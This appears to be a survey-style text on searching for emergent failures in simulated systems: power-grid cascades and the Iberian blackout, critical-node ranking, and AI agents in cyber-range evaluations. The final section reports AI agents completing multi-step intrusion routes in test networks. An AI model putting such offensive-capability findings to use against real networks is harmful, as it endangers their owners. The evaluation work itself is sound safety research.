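Adaptive stress testing also depends on the simulator's estimate of how likely each disturbance is. Small errors in these estimates multiply over a run. If the model overstates the likelihood of a disturbance by 10% at each of 50 steps, it overstates the likelihood of the whole sequence by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The search may then rank an implausible failure above a realistic one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge an error of this kind. The simulator left out the warnings about nearby traffic that real pilots receive before any instruction to climb or descend, and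 these warnings make sudden manoeuvres less likely.

One response is to correct the model during testing. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) starts with a model that takes little compute to run and predicts where a system will fail, then adjusts it using results from the system under test. The method found failures more efficiently, though a poor initial model may slow the correction in very complex systems. It also requires access to the system under test, which an outsider may not have.

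Another response is to use recordings of real operation. In *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Schallau (2025) recorded a platooning controller operating in its physical environment, then identified driving scenarios in the data and checked whether the controller had met its requirements. This avoids simulation errors, but a recording contains only situations that arose, so it cannot replace a search meant to find rare, dangerous combinations before they occur.

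## Searching for cascades in power grids

Grid operators simulate the loss of single lines, transformers and generators every day to check that the rest of the grid would cope. Large blackouts usually involve several losses, though, and a big grid has far too many combinations to simulate them all. Search programs handle this many combinations well, but they cannot find a cascade that spreads in a way their simulator leaves out. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread through rising voltage, which the simplest cascade simulators do not represent.

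### The N-1 rule

The usual standard is the N-1 rule, under which a grid of N elements must keep working after it loses any one of them. Suppose three identical lines run side by side from a power station to a city, and each can carry up to 100 megawatts. If each carries 60 and one fails, the other two carry 90 each, and the grid meets the rule. If each carries 70, the same failure puts 105 on each remaining line, which is over the limit. Protective equipment then disconnects both to prevent damage, and the city loses all 210 megawatts.

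Every line in the second case was well within its limit before the failure, so an operator looking only at current loads would see nothing wrong. The safe maximum is about 66.7 megawatts per line, because if one line fails, the other two have to carry the load of all three.

Power rarely divides so evenly in a real grid. Engineers estimate the new flow on line A after line B fails as

F_A + D × F_B

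where F_A and F_B are the flows before the failure and D is the share of B's flow that moves to A. In the example D is one half, which gives 60 + 0.5 × 60 = 90. The line that picks up the extra flow may be some distance away. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) found that simulated cascades follow a pattern of influence between lines that differs from the grid's physical layout.

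A grid that passes the N-1 test can still fail if it loses two elements together. If each of the three lines carries 60 megawatts, losing two leaves 180 on the third. Engineers call the loss of k elements an N-k contingency, and Clarfeld, Eppstein and Hines note that operators increasingly have to plan for these too. They also mention "hidden failures", defects in protective equipment that nobody notices until another fault exposes them.

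### Sampling the combinations

The number of ways to lose k elements out of N is

N! / (k! (N − k)!)

A grid of 10,000 elements has 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion triples. If each simulation took one second, a single computer would need about 19 months for the pairs and 5,300 years for the triples. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) treats an exhaustive search of a large grid as feasible but slow for pairs, and infeasible for larger combinations.

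Very few of the combinations are dangerous. In *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014) used a public test case with 2,896 lines and transformers, adjusted so that it passed the N-1 test. An exhaustive check found that 540 of the roughly 4.2 million pairs caused a large blackout, defined as one that cut off at least 5% of demand. Picking pairs at random would take about 7,800 simulations, on average, to find a harmful one.

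One response is to rule out harmless pairs instead of sampling them. MIT News described an algorithm that does this in 2013, and one of its developers said it was fast enough to update the list of dangerous pairs in real time.

Sampling can go further than pairs if earlier results guide it. The best-known example is the method in Eppstein and Hines (2012), *A "Random Chemistry" Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*. It starts with large random groups of outages, which easily black out a simulated grid, and narrows them down to small groups that still cause a blackout. On a model with 2,896 lines and transformers, it found 148,243 different sets of two to five outages that set off large cascades, and every outage in each set was necessary. Simpler screening, such as by how heavily lines were loaded beforehand, would have missed many of these sets.

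The search took little computation for its size. The number of simulations needed to find each set grows with the logarithm of the number of elements, so doubling the size of the grid adds only a fixed number of simulations.

Rezaei and colleagues also used the method to estimate how many harmful sets it had not yet found. The idea resembles drawing numbered balls from a jar and putting each one back. If the jar holds N balls, the expected number of different balls after i draws is

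N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^i)

With 540 balls, 540 draws would produce about 342 different ones. As repeats become more common, the number of different balls levels off, and the shape of the curve indicates the total. Rezaei and colleagues used a more flexible curve because it fitted their results better, and three separate runs all gave the correct total of 540 pairs. The estimate for triples, counting only those in which all three outages were needed, approached 64,000. The researchers could then estimate the overall risk of large blackouts at least 100 times faster than with ordinary random sampling.

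An estimate of what remains unfound is valuable because a search may stop finding failures only because it is covering the wrong places. But this estimate covers only failures that the simulator can produce. It also assumes that lines fail independently, whereas a single storm can take out several at once.

### How well the simulators agree

The 148,243 sets are unknown failures in a test system. How much we can learn from them about a real grid depends on the simulator, and cascades are hard to simulate. According to *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015), engineers know of dozens of ways a cascade could plausibly spread, and each simulator models a different, limited selection of them.

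The obvious way to check a simulator is to see whether it reproduces a real blackout, but researchers can seldom do this because complete records of blackouts are rare. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) attributes this to a lack of systematic data collection and, in some cases, confidentiality. Existing records may also describe the grid differently from the model, which caused serious problems for an early attempt to locate recorded North American outages in a network model. Researchers can adjust a simulator until it reproduces one past blackout, but nobody knows whether this improves its predictions of others.

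Many researchers compare overall statistics instead. In real grids, the chance of a blackout larger than s falls off roughly as a power of s, so very large blackouts are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. *Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020), which presents a way of planning generation to keep the risk of cascades low, found this pattern in its simulations. The match is reassuring but a weak test, because a simulator could get the distribution of blackout sizes right and still be wrong about which outages cause the blackouts.

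The same paper ran its generation plans through a second simulator, which also gave the safer plans a lower chance of medium and large cascades. However, its probabilities were not directly comparable with those of the first. Earlier comparisons across many simulators had the same problem, which the paper attributes to differing assumptions. Cascade simulators are therefore probably better at showing which of two plans is safer than at estimating how likely a blackout is.

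### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. More than 50 million people went without electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors that let voltage rise out of control, rather than to a single root cause.

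Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the flow in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Power lines do both. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that a line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage V and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current I. Its net production is roughly

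aV² − bI²

where a and b depend on the line. Halving the current cuts the absorption to a quarter, so lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

Spanish rules had most wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to the electricity they generated:

Q = kP

Here P is the plant's output and Q is the reactive power it absorbs. Voltage does not appear in the formula, so a plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if voltage was already too high.

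Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence of events, based on the panel's report:

1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power flows oscillated twice, for several minutes each time. Operators in Spain and France cut exports and reconnected lines. The oscillations died down, but voltage rose because the lines were carrying less.
2. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and absorbed less reactive power as a result. Some smaller plants cut their output or disconnected, and voltage rose further.
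3. At 12:32:57, a transformer disconnected because of high voltage and took 355 megawatts of generation with it. Another 1,655 megawatts disconnected between 12:33:16 and 12:33:18. Each loss removed more absorption and raised the voltage again.
4. Frequency fell, and the peninsula's generators lost step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand.
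5. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24, and both countries' grids collapsed.

The automatic systems in the fourth step worked as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation. According to Bialek, cutting off customers reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage and disconnected more generators.

### Protection and voltage control under different owners

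The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, was responsible for keeping voltage within limits. The equipment that disconnected the generators belonged to other companies, which used it to protect their own plants, much as data centres in Virginia protected themselves in July 2024. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, notes that many renewable plants also reach the grid through substations owned by third parties, and that high voltage disconnected some of those. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review.

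The voltage rules for these owners left almost no safety margin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while most of Europe sets the limit at 420. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be within the operator's limit while some plants were about to disconnect, as their own rules allowed.

At least ten of the disconnections violated the requirements, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The panel found that several large conventional plants provided the required reactive power less than 75% of the time but faced no financial penalty. Red Eléctrica could have lowered the voltage with reactors, which absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them on by hand and ran out of time.

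The blackout was only partly an emergent failure, because some parts did not behave as the rules required. But the rules did permit the fixed ratio, the manual reactors and the narrow gap between limits, and the panel concluded that no factor would have caused the collapse by itself.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

The standard studies do not appear to have covered this sequence. Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations had shown that the system was N-1 secure all morning. An N-1 study can check voltages as well as line loads, but it starts with the loss of one element. Here, many small simultaneous changes had been raising the voltage for nearly a minute before the first transformer disconnected.

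The studies also assumed that other owners' generating units would meet their legal obligations. Red Eléctrica (2025) stated in its own defence that its daily calculations always make this assumption. This may be a reasonable way to run a grid, but no study based on it could have found a cascade that depended on plants failing to meet those obligations.

EPRI also notes that control rooms typically rerun their safety simulations every five or ten minutes, while the collapse took about 90 seconds. Operators had made over a hundred manual switching changes that affected voltage that morning, and quick switching can outpace the simulations. EPRI adds that no report documents which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

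The choice of oracle would have mattered too, because a search that used Europe's official scale for grid incidents would have found nothing wrong until generators began to disconnect. A section of the final report, reprinted in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), compares the event with that scale. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations did not violate any of its criteria either.

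But there had been warnings. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind but also finds that its root causes were very similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe. EPRI describes persistent high voltage in Spain that frequently caused disconnections. Agence Europe reports that the Spanish government's investigation acknowledged a lack of planning and foresight at Red Eléctrica.

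The panel ran simulations after the event and found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Existing simulators can therefore represent this kind of failure, at least once someone knows the right inputs. A search before the event would have needed the plants' actual protection settings, their actual contribution to voltage control and the behaviour of rooftop solar panels, but this information was spread across many owners. Grid operators could not see the rooftop panels at all, and the evidence that high voltage had disconnected them came from the inverter manufacturers.

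Many cascade studies use a simplification called DC power flow, which treats voltage as constant everywhere. A simulator that uses it and tracks only overloaded lines would not have produced the blackout, however many trials it ran, because the lines in Spain would have seemed safer as their loads fell.

### Learning to limit a cascade

Much of the recent machine-learning research on cascades is about stopping them once they have started. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method also used in adaptive stress testing, but here the program is rewarded for keeping the grid running.

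*Mitigating Multi-Stage Cascading Failure by Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu and Liu, 2019) describes an early attempt to train a program to limit cascading failures in a simulated grid. The grid was a modified version of the IEEE 118-bus system, a public test grid with 118 buses, or points where lines, generators or customers connect. Each run included up to three disturbances in a row. After each disturbance, the program chose how heavily the lines could be loaded when the simulated operator rescheduled generation. The grid ended in a stable state in 77% of 400 runs, but it is hard to tell how much the program helped because the paper does not report how often the grid did so without it.

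Random switching soon blacks out the simulated grid, so a program learning by trial and error gets little data on what comes later. *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* (Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues, 2024) uses the estimate F_A + D × F_B to suggest actions that would relieve the most heavily loaded line. On a 36-bus test grid, the average run lasted 4,734 of a possible 8,062 time steps with no intervention, 5,929 with a program that had explored at random, and up to 6,761 with one that had followed the suggestions.

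Sami, Biswas and Naeini (2026), in *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems*, compared six learning programs on three public test grids. Three of the programs used the pattern of connections between lines. Each cascade began with two random line failures, and after every further failure a program could switch off a line to redirect power, or do nothing. The researchers trained the programs on 400 cascades and tested them on 100 others. The table shows the results for the best program, which used the connections.

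| Test grid | Lines in the grid | Average lines lost with no control | Average lines lost with the best program | Reduction in lost demand | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 39-bus | 46 | 19.2 | 16.2 | 27.8% | 56 minutes |
| IEEE 57-bus | 80 | 26.3 | 20.9 | 24.5% | 33 minutes |
| IEEE 118-bus | 186 | 102.3 | 87.4 | 4.8% | 10.3 hours |

The training needed only one workstation. But the reduction in lost demand nearly disappeared on the largest grid, which is still far smaller than a national one. With the other five programs, that grid lost more lines than it did with no intervention, counting the lines the programs switched off deliberately. Switching lines at random, or by a simple rule, made cascades larger on all three grids.

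Limiting a cascade in a model is different from discovering one that the model does not contain. Sami and colleagues generated their cascades by picking two lines at random, after which the simulator disconnected the most overloaded line at each step until none was overloaded. The programs learned to respond to this process, so they could not have revealed cascades that develop in any other way.

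The simulator also used DC power flow, so a program trained in it could not learn that switching a line affects voltage. This gap matters because the operators in Spain and France were switching lines to calm the grid, and the harm came from the effect on voltage. A program that limits overloads well in the model might make the same mistake faster than the operators did.

### Interactions between power-electronic controllers

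Wind farms, solar plants and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, software-controlled devices that convert direct current to alternating current. Bialek warns that the inverters' many control loops can interact in unintended and harmful ways. Engineers have seen oscillations in many places, including Scotland in 2021, that they do not yet understand well.

A small example shows how two controllers that are stable alone can be unstable together. Let x and y be the errors that two controllers are trying to remove. When each works alone, its error shrinks at a rate equal to its size:

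dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −y

Now suppose that the grid connects them, so that each error also feeds into the other:

dx/dt = −x + 2y and dy/dt = −y + 2x

If x and y both start at 1, each grows at a rate of −1 + 2 = 1, and both keep growing. Neither manufacturer would have found a fault by testing its own controller. In real inverters, which have many more variables, the growth is often oscillatory.

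The first oscillation on the day of the Iberian blackout might have been an example of this, but accounts differ. Power Magazine's summary of the final report describes an instability driven by inverters in one part of southern Spain. Bialek attributes the oscillation to faulty controls at a single solar plant, which would make it an ordinary fault.

To screen for such interactions, engineers write the equations for all the controllers and the grid between them, and calculate whether small disturbances die away. This takes far less computing than a search through billions of outages. The equations are hard to get, however, because manufacturers often treat their control software as a trade secret.

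A common compromise is a sealed model, which an engineer can run but not read. The engineer can co-simulate several of these models, or disturb each one slightly at a range of frequencies and use the responses to work out whether the combination would be stable.

Sealed models also have drawbacks. An engineer who finds an oscillation cannot see which line of code or setting causes it, and has to ask the manufacturers, who may each blame the other's product. Stability also depends on how much power is flowing and which lines are in service, so a combination that passes at noon may fail at night. And the model has to match the installed equipment. The Iberian investigation found that some conventional plants seemed to be running on their manufacturers' default settings instead of the full range the grid rules required.

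The panel recommended that grid operators across continental Europe share models of how their systems respond to disturbances, and install more high-resolution monitors to detect oscillations and locate their source. Monitoring needs no access to anyone's software, but it can detect an interaction only after it has begun.

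## Ranking critical points in networks

Network science represents a system as nodes, such as substations or routers, and the links between them. This takes much less data than simulating a power grid, which requires details of its lines, generators and protective equipment. Grids, railways and the internet can all be described this way, so a program can in principle rank the most important points in any of them, or in several systems joined together. But the ranking depends on what the network includes and on how failures spread in the model.

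### What makes a node critical

The simplest measure of a node's importance is its degree, the number of links it has. Another is betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through it. *Critical Nodes Identification in Complex Networks* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) surveys many others and lists the lack of a method that works on every kind of network as an open problem.

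A node can rank last by degree and first by betweenness. Suppose a network has two groups of ten nodes, and each node is linked to all the others in its group. One extra node joins the groups by linking to one node in each group. It has the lowest degree in the network, two, but the highest betweenness, because all 100 shortest paths between the groups run through it. Removing it disconnects the two groups.

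It is harder to assess the loss of several nodes, because their effects combine. Researchers call the general problem network dismantling. The task is to find the smallest set of nodes whose removal from a network of N nodes achieves

(size of the largest connected piece) / N ≤ θ

where θ is a threshold such as 10%. The problem is NP-hard, so on large networks researchers settle for methods that find good answers quickly.

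### Overload after the loss of one node

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, turned betweenness into a simple model of a cascade. They assume that every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of power or information along the shortest path. A node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it, and its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L

where L is its load before anything fails. The tolerance α represents spare capacity, so with α = 0.2 each node can carry 20% more than its initial load. When a node fails, traffic moves to the shortest paths that remain. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

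A ring of five nodes is enough to show this. Each node lies on one shortest path, the one between its two neighbours, so its load is 1. Removing a node leaves a chain of four, in which the two middle nodes each have a load of 2. If α is less than 1, both fail, and the two end nodes lose contact with each other.

In a large network with evenly spread links, traffic has many other routes around a missing node. Motter and Lai simulated networks of 5,000 nodes in which every node had exactly three links, and removing one node caused no cascade even when the tolerance α was only 0.05. They also simulated networks with about the same average number of links but with a few hubs that had far more than the other nodes. At the same tolerance, removing one key node from these networks could reduce the largest connected piece to less than 10% of the original network. Removing a random node seldom did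 much damage, because most nodes carry little load.

They also applied the model to a map of a real power grid with 4,941 nodes. Even with α = 1, removing one heavily loaded node left the largest piece with less than half of the grid. Taken literally, this would mean a grid with twice the capacity it needs could fall apart after losing one substation. Grid operators check for the loss of single elements every day, so the result probably reflects the model more than the grid.

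### Two networks that depend on each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied a pair of networks, A and B, in which each node needs one particular partner in the other network. A power station might need a communication node to control it, for example, while that node needs the station's electricity. Their model has no loads. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected piece of its own network. The cascade has three stages:

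1. Some nodes in A fail at random, and so do their partners in B.
2. These losses break B into pieces. Nodes outside the largest piece stop working, along with their partners in A.
3. A breaks up further, which disables more of B, and so on until neither network loses any more nodes.

For two random networks with an average of k links per node, Buldyrev and colleagues proved that both collapse completely if the share of A's nodes that survive the initial failure is below

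2.4554 / k

A single random network with an average of k links per node keeps a large connected piece as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive. With four links per node, it keeps that piece until 75% of its nodes have failed, while the pair collapses after about 39% have failed. With 2.5 links per node, the figures are 60% and less than 2%. The paper's warning that "a very small fraction" of failures can destroy both networks therefore applies mainly to sparse networks.

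The pair also collapses more abruptly than a single network, whose largest piece shrinks smoothly to nothing as more nodes fail. In the pair with four links per node, the largest working piece still contains about 31% of the nodes just before the threshold, and then disappears. A test that stopped just short of the threshold would show a damaged system that still worked.

Hubs hold a single network together after random failures. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node fails. An owner who tested only one network could therefore miss that its hubs are a weakness.

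Abrupt collapse can also occur without coupling. Using Motter and Lai's model, Kornbluth, Barach and colleagues (2018) found in *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* that overload can make a single network collapse suddenly once the initial damage passes a threshold that depends on α.

### Learning which nodes to remove

In December 2026, *Nature Communications* published a paper on CritRL, a program that learns to find critical nodes. Computer scientists at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute developed it with colleagues from IBM Research and elsewhere. It uses reinforcement learning, which suits the problem because removing a node changes the network in which the program must choose the next one. Saxena's *Reinforcement Learning for Network Science* (2026) surveys many applications of this idea.

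The Russian trade press report *Выдернуть один провод, обрушить целую систему* ("Pull out one wire, bring down a whole system") (Antipov, 2026) describes how CritRL works. During training, CritRL removes nodes one after another and measures how much each removal breaks up the network. A neural network assesses each node from its position among its neighbours and the structure of the whole network. This allows it to identify a node like the one joining the two groups of ten, which counting links would miss.

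The researchers trained CritRL on four kinds of artificial network, each with 40 to 50 nodes, and it then handled real networks with thousands. They also tested it on three sets of genetic data, each from ten patients, to study how interactions between genes change as healthy cells become cancerous. The genes it ranked highly included more known cancer genes than would be expected by chance. Because those genes were already known, experiments would still have to confirm any new candidates.

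Antipov gives no figures comparing CritRL with other methods, which matters because simple methods are hard to beat. *NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 dismantling methods, not including CritRL, on 185 networks ranging from 14 nodes to 1.69 million. The table shows how much of a network some of these methods had to remove before its largest piece contained at most 10% of the original nodes.

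| Method | How it chooses nodes | Median share of nodes removed | Networks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance | 77.3% | 100% |
| Adaptive Degree | Most links, recounted after each removal | 16.1% | 100% |
| CoreHD | Fixed procedure without learning | 10.7% | 100% |
| BPD | Fixed procedure without learning | 10.7% | 98.4% |
| Stable-AGDM+R | Neural network, then restores unneeded removals | 11.4% | 90.8% |
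| FINDER | Reinforcement learning | 15.3% | 100% |
| MIND | Reinforcement learning | 14.7% | 85.4% |
| LLM4CN | Search for programs with a language model | 19.5% | 54.6% |

Each method's median covers only the networks it completed, which can make methods that failed on large networks look better than they are. Even so, CoreHD and BPD did better than any of the learning methods in the table, and typically took under two seconds. LLM4CN typically took well over an hour.

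MIND, like CritRL, trains on small artificial networks. Its developers' paper, *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025), reports state-of-the-art results on networks of over a million nodes, but in the wider comparison MIND failed to complete about one network in seven. CritRL may well do better, but its ability to handle large networks after training on small ones is not enough to show that.

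The choice of measure also affects the ranking of methods, so "critical" has no single meaning even on a complete and accurate map. BPD and CoreHD reach the 10% target with few removals, but they leave many pairs of nodes connected along the way, so they score poorly on a measure that counts those pairs.

The university's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes CritRL as a model "to prevent network failures". According to Antipov, CritRL estimates what would happen if a node failed but doesn't predict when one will fail, and nobody has yet shown that it can prevent a real failure. The model could help an owner decide which servers or routers to back up.

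### When the shape of a grid misleads

Electricity flows along all available paths at once, not just the shortest one. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how much this matters. They removed up to ten nodes at a time from models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid and from a standard test grid, and measured the damage in three ways.

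Two of the measures were topological, meaning that they used only the map. One was the average distance between nodes. The other, connectivity loss, was

C = 1 − (average share of generators that a node can still reach)

If a grid has ten generators and the average node can still reach nine, C is 0.1. The third measure was blackout size in a cascade simulator that calculated power flows.

Across all the simulations for the 40 areas, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477, so connectivity loss accounted for only about 23% of the variation. When the researchers removed the nodes with the highest betweenness, the correlation fell to 0.138. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues concluded that connectivity loss roughly indicates the smallest blackout to expect, because a cascade can then enlarge the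 blackout to almost any size.

The worst losses also differed by measure. The worst nodes to lose were those with high betweenness when measured by average distance, those with the most links when measured by connectivity loss, and those carrying the most power in the simulator. An owner with money to protect a few substations could choose different ones depending on the measure.

A 2009 paper used a topological model to argue that losing nodes with little load could cause disproportionately large failures. The claim was controversial and drew attention from the US government and press. In Hines and colleagues' simulator, losing the ten nodes that carried the least power cut off 5% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 72% for the ten that carried the most. The two studies defined load differently, but Hines and colleagues found no sign that lightly used nodes were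 a major danger.

The simulator simplified the physics too, because it used DC power flow, which ignores changes in voltage. A low correlation with its results shows that the topological measures miss the effects of power flows, but not how well either approach predicts real blackouts.

### Where shape is still informative

Hines and colleagues accepted that topological measures show some general trends, and later work with a physical model supports this. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, compared five network structures, each with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. One was a model of the Polish grid, and the others were artificial. They used a simple contagion model, in which a node failed if too many of its neighbours had failed, and a second model that calculated power flows.

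The contagion and power-flow models ranked the five structures in nearly the same order. The square lattice and the Polish grid were the most fragile, and the network with hubs was the most robust against random failures. But the contagion model made the lattice and the Polish grid look much more robust than the power-flow model did. A network's shape was therefore a fair guide to its safety ranking but a poor guide to how safe it was.

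A network's shape can matter more when failures spread along its links. In communication networks, broken links can send messages in circles. Quanta Magazine's *Network Researchers Nail Down Theory of ‘Perfect Resilience’* (2026) reports that computer scientists have traced this problem to four simple network structures. A search for those structures needs no model of voltage or current, but it would miss conflicts between private routing policies, which depend on the network owners' preferences as well as on the links.

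### When more interdependence helps

Korkali and colleagues also tested the claim that coupling makes networks fragile. They connected the Polish grid model to a communication network and varied the share of nodes linked across the two. Each trial began with the failure of a random 5% of nodes. Their main measure was the probability, estimated from 1,000 trials, that the grid could still serve at least half of its demand after the cascade.

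The communication network let a control centre collect measurements and adjust generation or demand to relieve overloaded lines. The researchers tried three assumptions about how failures cross between the networks:

| Version | What happens when a part fails | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communication nodes keep working during power failures | Safer |
| Intermediate | A communication node may fail if its area loses power; the grid loses control of places it cannot reach | Safer |
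| Vulnerable | As above, but a failed communication node also shuts down the power equipment it serves | More fragile |

In the intermediate version, the probability that a communication node fails equals the share of local demand that has lost power. If half the local demand has lost power, the node has a 50% chance of failing. This version represents backup batteries that usually work but may not last.

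When Korkali and colleagues ran a version of Buldyrev's model on the same grid, more coupling always made things worse. This is because connections in Buldyrev's model can only transmit failures, while those in their own model can also carry instructions that stop a cascade. In the vulnerable version of their model, the harm outweighed that benefit, but they consider that version unrealistic because engineers design control systems to avoid such failures.

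Korkali and colleagues also dispute Buldyrev's main example, the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003. Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model by linking each internet server on a map of Italy to the nearest power station. But grid operators control their equipment through private networks, mostly with battery backup. According to Korkali and colleagues, communication failures reportedly made it harder to restore power, which prolonged the blackout rather than spreading it.

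The benefit of coupling depends on an optimistic assumption about control. The simulated control centre calculates the best response once a minute from the measurements it can reach. Real control rooms can respond too slowly, as in the Iberian blackout. The communication network is also custom-built for the grid it controls, so the model does not test what happens when two owners have different aims. The result shows that coupling can reduce risk under plausible conditions, but not that it usually does.

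### What a map leaves out

Ranking methods estimate which components of an already mapped network, such as substations or routers, matter most. They may show that an inconspicuous component matters more than anyone thought. But they cannot find an interaction that is missing from both the network map and the model's rules.

In the British power disturbance of August 2019, some trains stopped because their software reacted to a dip in frequency, although their electricity supply never failed. A map of the grid and the railway would show the supply but not the software's reaction. Anyone who knew enough to add that reaction to the map would have little need to search for the failure.

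Most of these studies also start by removing nodes, but an emergent failure can happen with no part missing. Even when a part does fail, removing it from the model may not reproduce the effects. For example, removing one power line would not have reproduced the repeated voltage dips that made Virginia's data centres disconnect in July 2024.

A more detailed map can help, but the modeller has to decide what goes into it. In *A network perspective on assessing system architectures*, Potts, Sartor and colleagues (2020) modelled two real systems of systems as networks, one for military communications and one for search and rescue. The nodes included services, functions and software as well as equipment. Both networks withstood random losses fairly well and targeted losses less well, as many networks do. But Potts and colleagues warn that such results are sensitive to what the modeller includes,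 and they found no settled way to describe how failure passes between different kinds of nodes, such as a piece of software and the service that uses it.

Some newer learning methods can handle networks that change. *Beyond Static Graph World Models* (Schutz, Hawes and Darvariu, 2026) presents a program that predicts how links appear and disappear, even when only some of the nodes' properties are visible. The program assumes that the current links are always visible, which is rarely true of systems whose owners keep their dependencies private.

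## What AI agents have found in cyber capability evaluations

AI agents that look for security weaknesses usually have to explore a network to find out what is on it, whereas a program that ranks a network's nodes needs a map before it can start. Evaluators test this ability in a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attack and defence. By late 2026 the strongest agents could combine weaknesses on different machines into a route that nobody had planned, typically in less than a day. But breaking into one organisation's network is a different task from finding out how several organisations' systems might fail together.

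### How a range evaluation works

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after their release, has built several ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. Its designers planted a route through the network and divided it into 32 steps, from a first look around to full control. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. A run goes roughly like this:

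1. The evaluators give the model a goal and a computer on the simulated network, with ordinary security-testing software.
2. The model writes a command. A program called a scaffold runs the command and returns the output.
3. The model reads the output and chooses its next command.
4. The run ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up its budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.
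5. The evaluators count the completed steps, reset the network and run the test again.

This is automated search, because the result of each command guides the next. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets little information from a run beyond which code the input reached, while a language model can also read an error message and work out what it implies about a machine it has not yet seen.

Evaluators repeat the test because the same model can reach the goal in one run and get lost in the next. If it succeeds in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

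1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs. An owner who runs an agent on a test copy can ignore the failed runs, but an intruder on a live network might set off an alarm with each one.

Counting steps gives weak models partial credit, but it can overstate their progress. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, reports that the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole route, so the run covered 43% of the route by time. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole route to 20 hours.

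Counting completed runs has the opposite drawback, because the count barely rises until a model is very reliable. If every step has the same chance q of success and a failed step ends the run, the chance of completing all 32 steps is q³². A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its runs, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish about 52%. Real agents can go back and try again, so the calculation is crude, but it helps explain how the share of runs completed rose from zero to more than half in a few months.

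### The record on the first two ranges

With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the newest models in the study averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps and never got past the third.

Larger budgets helped too. The study found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

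steps ≈ a + b log₁₀(tokens)

Here a and b depend on the model, and each tenfold increase in the token budget adds about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

A bigger budget alone would probably not have been enough to finish the route, though. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with up to 100 million tokens, about six more than with 10 million. If each tenfold increase in tokens kept adding that many steps, the remaining 16 would take roughly 380 times as many tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, completed the whole route within the existing budget in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

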